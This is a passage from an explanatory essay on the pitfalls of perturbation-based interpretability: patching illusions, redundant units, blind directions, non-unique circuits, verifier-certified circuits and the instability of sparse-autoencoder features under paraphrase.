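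They don't reject patching in general. In the same sentence-completion task, they found another direction that encodes the names' positions, in the hidden state passed between layers, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's internal workings. In the invented example, patching the whole layer exposes the illusion. Another check is to remove from v whatever the later weights ignore and patch what remains. The effect disappears in the example, but it should survive for a direction that the model really uses. If the goal is to control the model's behaviour rather than explain it, the patch has succeeded even if it works through a dormant pathway.

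### Redundant and backup components

The inference from no damage to no use fails when two units carry the same information. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are both 3 whenever a certain feature is present, and that later layers compute the margin

1 − ReLU(3 − h₁ − h₂).

The margin is 1 with both units intact, and it stays at 1 if we set only one of them to zero. If we set both to zero, it falls to −2 and the network gives the wrong answer. Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, even if we recorded the margin instead of the accuracy.

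Testing units in groups reveals redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three.

In other cases, removing one component activates later ones that are normally dormant, and these make up for the loss. McGrath and co-workers found this in large language models, according to Makelov and colleagues. When this happens, a patching test can miss a component that the model ordinarily uses.

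Suppose one component adds a = 3 to a score and a later one adds ReLU(2 − a), which is normally zero. Removing the first component makes the second add 2, so the score falls by only 1. If we hold the second component at zero during the test, the score falls by 3. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much the model loses without the component, while the second measures how much the component contributes in normal operation.

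Removing parts one at a time can also make them look more necessary than they are. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three hidden units and an input x between 0 and 1. The first two units both compute ReLU(x), and the third passes on x. The output is the first unit minus the second plus the third.

| Units removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | x |
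| First | 0 |
| Second | 2x |
| Third | 0 |
| First and second | x |

Removing any one unit changes the output, even though the third unit can produce the same output alone. The first unit matters only because it cancels the second.

### Large changes that leave the decision alone

The content of an input can also change greatly without changing the decision. In the earlier toy network, adding 0.4 to the first and fourth inputs turns (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4) into (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8) but leaves the pre-activations at exactly 0.5 and 0.1. This change is nearly eight times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary between the classes.

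The network does use these two inputs. Adding 0.4 to the fourth input alone changes the pre-activations to −0.3 and 0.5 and reverses the decision. The joint change has no effect because its two parts cancel in both weighted sums.

Any layer with fewer units than inputs has blind directions, along which its input can change without affecting its output. One of the classifiers that Hadad and colleagues studied has only 13 units in its first hidden layer but still classifies 95.20% of MNIST test images correctly. A change to the image that is perpendicular to all 13 weight vectors has no effect on the network. Since each image has 784 pixels, there are at least 784 − 13 = 771 independent blind directions.

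This leaves room for very large changes. If we change an image of a 3 into an image of an 8, but leave out the part of the change that affects the 13 units, every logit stays the same as for the 3. With random weights, the omitted part would typically be only √(13/784), or about 13%, of the length of the full change, so the new image would look much like the 8. The omitted part should be larger in a trained network, because training adapts the weights to differences between digits. Some pixels might also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so how much a valid image can change without affecting the logits is an empirical question.

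A stable decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the network responds to what people see in the image. But exact insensitivity can rule out some proposed features, because the classifier can't be using a feature that varies only along the 771 blind directions.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Interpretability researchers call a set of components that seems to produce a behaviour a circuit. Even a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It combines six components by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

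v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = 0

Equal components cancel, so the network's output is x₂. Component v₁ alone produces this output, and so does the pair v₂ and v₄, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, both give the correct output for every input, and neither works if we remove any part of it.

Perturbing the components doesn't show which circuit is the mechanism. Flipping any one of the six reverses the output for every input, even flipping v₆, which is always 0 in normal operation. Choosing the smallest circuit, v₁, gives the reader a shorter explanation, but the network still computes all six components.

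With six components, we know the whole wiring, and the ambiguity arises only when we try to summarise it. For large networks, however, a summary is the only explanation people can use. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Ambiguity also arises for a linear readout, where distance and magnitude rules describe the same function, so no test of the network's behaviour can distinguish them.

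### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually look for circuits by removing components one at a time and checking whether the output stays close to the full network's on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on outputs over a whole range of inputs. Their procedure removes a component only if the verifier can prove that, for every image in the range, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output on the same image. For classifiers, they compare the logit of the correct class.

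For comparison, they built circuits in the usual way, using three sample images for each, and checked whether these circuits held over the same range. The circuits' components are single units for MNIST and, for the other tasks, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Components, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold over the range (%) | Components, proof |
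|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| German traffic signs | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

All the circuits found by proof hold over the range, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. But they take far longer to find, averaging about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10 compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

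The low success rates for sampled circuits depend partly on the criterion. For MNIST, the criterion allowed the correct class's logit to differ by at most 2. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to keep half of the original margin over the runner-up class, 73% of the sampled circuits met this requirement.

One CIFAR-10 example shows what a sampled circuit can miss. For an image of a bird, the sampled and proof-based circuits shared three filters in the first layer, but the proof-based circuit also kept a fourth. In an adversarial version of the image, much of the perturbation lay below the bird. The three shared filters gave negative or nearly neutral values there, and only the fourth gave strong positive ones. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this filter may help to stabilise the signal.

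This is a plausible account of one image, but it wasn't tested by removing only that filter from the finished circuit. The procedure keeps a component whenever the verifier fails to certify the circuit without it, and the verifier can fail because it runs out of time. The result also depends on the order in which the procedure tries components, so the filter may be necessary only because of what the procedure had already removed.

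The range of perturbations also affects which components belong to the circuit. For MNIST, the average circuit found by proof grew from 14.5 units when each pixel could change by 0.005 to 28.8 when it could change by 0.05. The whole network has 34 units, including its ten outputs. A small circuit that is correct for very small changes to an image may therefore have to include most of the network to remain correct for slightly larger ones.

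Hadad and colleagues also varied the values they gave to components outside the circuit. Using averages did not reliably produce better circuits than using zeros, although researchers often choose averages because zeros can create off-distribution activations. When the outside components could take any values that nearby images produce, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros still held, depending on the task, compared with 33% to 63% of those found with averages.

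A proof removes the risk that a circuit works only on the chosen samples, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Both circuits in the exclusive-or example match the network on every possible input, so both would pass.

### Features that change under paraphrase

Language models are too large to verify whole in this way, so Ladner and Althoff studied them one layer at a time. They looked at interpretable replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model with a small number of active features. These include sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders imitate the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

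Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia and recorded the hidden states for one chosen word. The ranges of each hidden-state coordinate across the paraphrases form a box. They searched this box for the point that most changed the replacement network's 20 strongest features. The table shows the overlap between the original and changed lists of features, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means the lists contain the same features.

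| Model and replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the lists have about 11 of 20 features in common after a synonym replacement and about 5 after rephrasing.

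The search could choose any point in the box, so these figures don't show what happens for real paraphrases. If two sentences' hidden states differ in all 768 of GPT-2's coordinates, the box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two are the states of real sentences. The search can pick the most harmful value for each coordinate separately, as the fast gradient sign method does for pixels. The resulting activations may be off-distribution, so this evidence against replacement networks is open to the same objection as evidence from patching.

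The same caution applies to the paper's opening example, where swapping in a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", seems to remove the biological features from a sentence about culturing a sample. The activation without those features came from a targeted search of the region around the paraphrases, not from the reworded sentence.

A change in the features could also accurately reflect a change in the model itself. GPT-2 predicts a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym. To test the replacement networks more directly, Ladner and Althoff bounded how far their outputs could differ from the outputs they were meant to imitate. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Both the proven upper limit and the largest difference found by an attack increased, so overly cautious bounds can't fully explain the growth.

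They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce the gap over each whole box. This lowered the proven upper limit by about 90%, but they could guarantee only that at least two or three of the original top 20 features would remain in the list. More may remain in practice. The retrained autoencoder also has only about 14 active features for an average input, so its top 20 usually has to include some inactive ones.

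The benefit of retraining also depended on the size of the perturbations. When Ladner and Althoff let every coordinate vary by the same amount instead of using the paraphrases, retraining reduced the median upper limit from 320 to 95 for variations of up to 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 for variations of up to 0.01.

### What perturbations do establish

A perturbation experiment shows that a particular change to a network caused a particular change in its output. This is true whatever the units represent, and even when the altered activations are off-distribution. In the patching example, pushing the activations along v makes the model answer Paris, but this does not show that the model uses v when it answers without the patch.

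A sensitivity result applies only to the inputs, perturbation sizes and outputs tested. Testing more samples can make a wider claim more plausible, but a single exception disproves it. A verifier can sometimes prove the claim for a whole range of inputs.

Adversarial perturbations are well suited to refuting explanations that make definite predictions. If a circuit is claimed to reproduce a classifier's output for all images within a certain distance of a given image, one image in that range on which they disagree refutes the claim. About 81% of the sampled MNIST circuits failed in this way. The experiments on non-robust features also refute the idea that image classifiers rely only on patterns that people recognise.

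A missing effect can also refute an explanation, but only if the explanation predicts an effect under the conditions of the test. In the example with two redundant units, removing one has no effect, which refutes the claim that the network needs that unit but not the claim that the network uses it, because the second claim doesn't predict an effect while the other unit remains. To test whether the network uses the feature that both units carry, an experimenter would have to remove them together.
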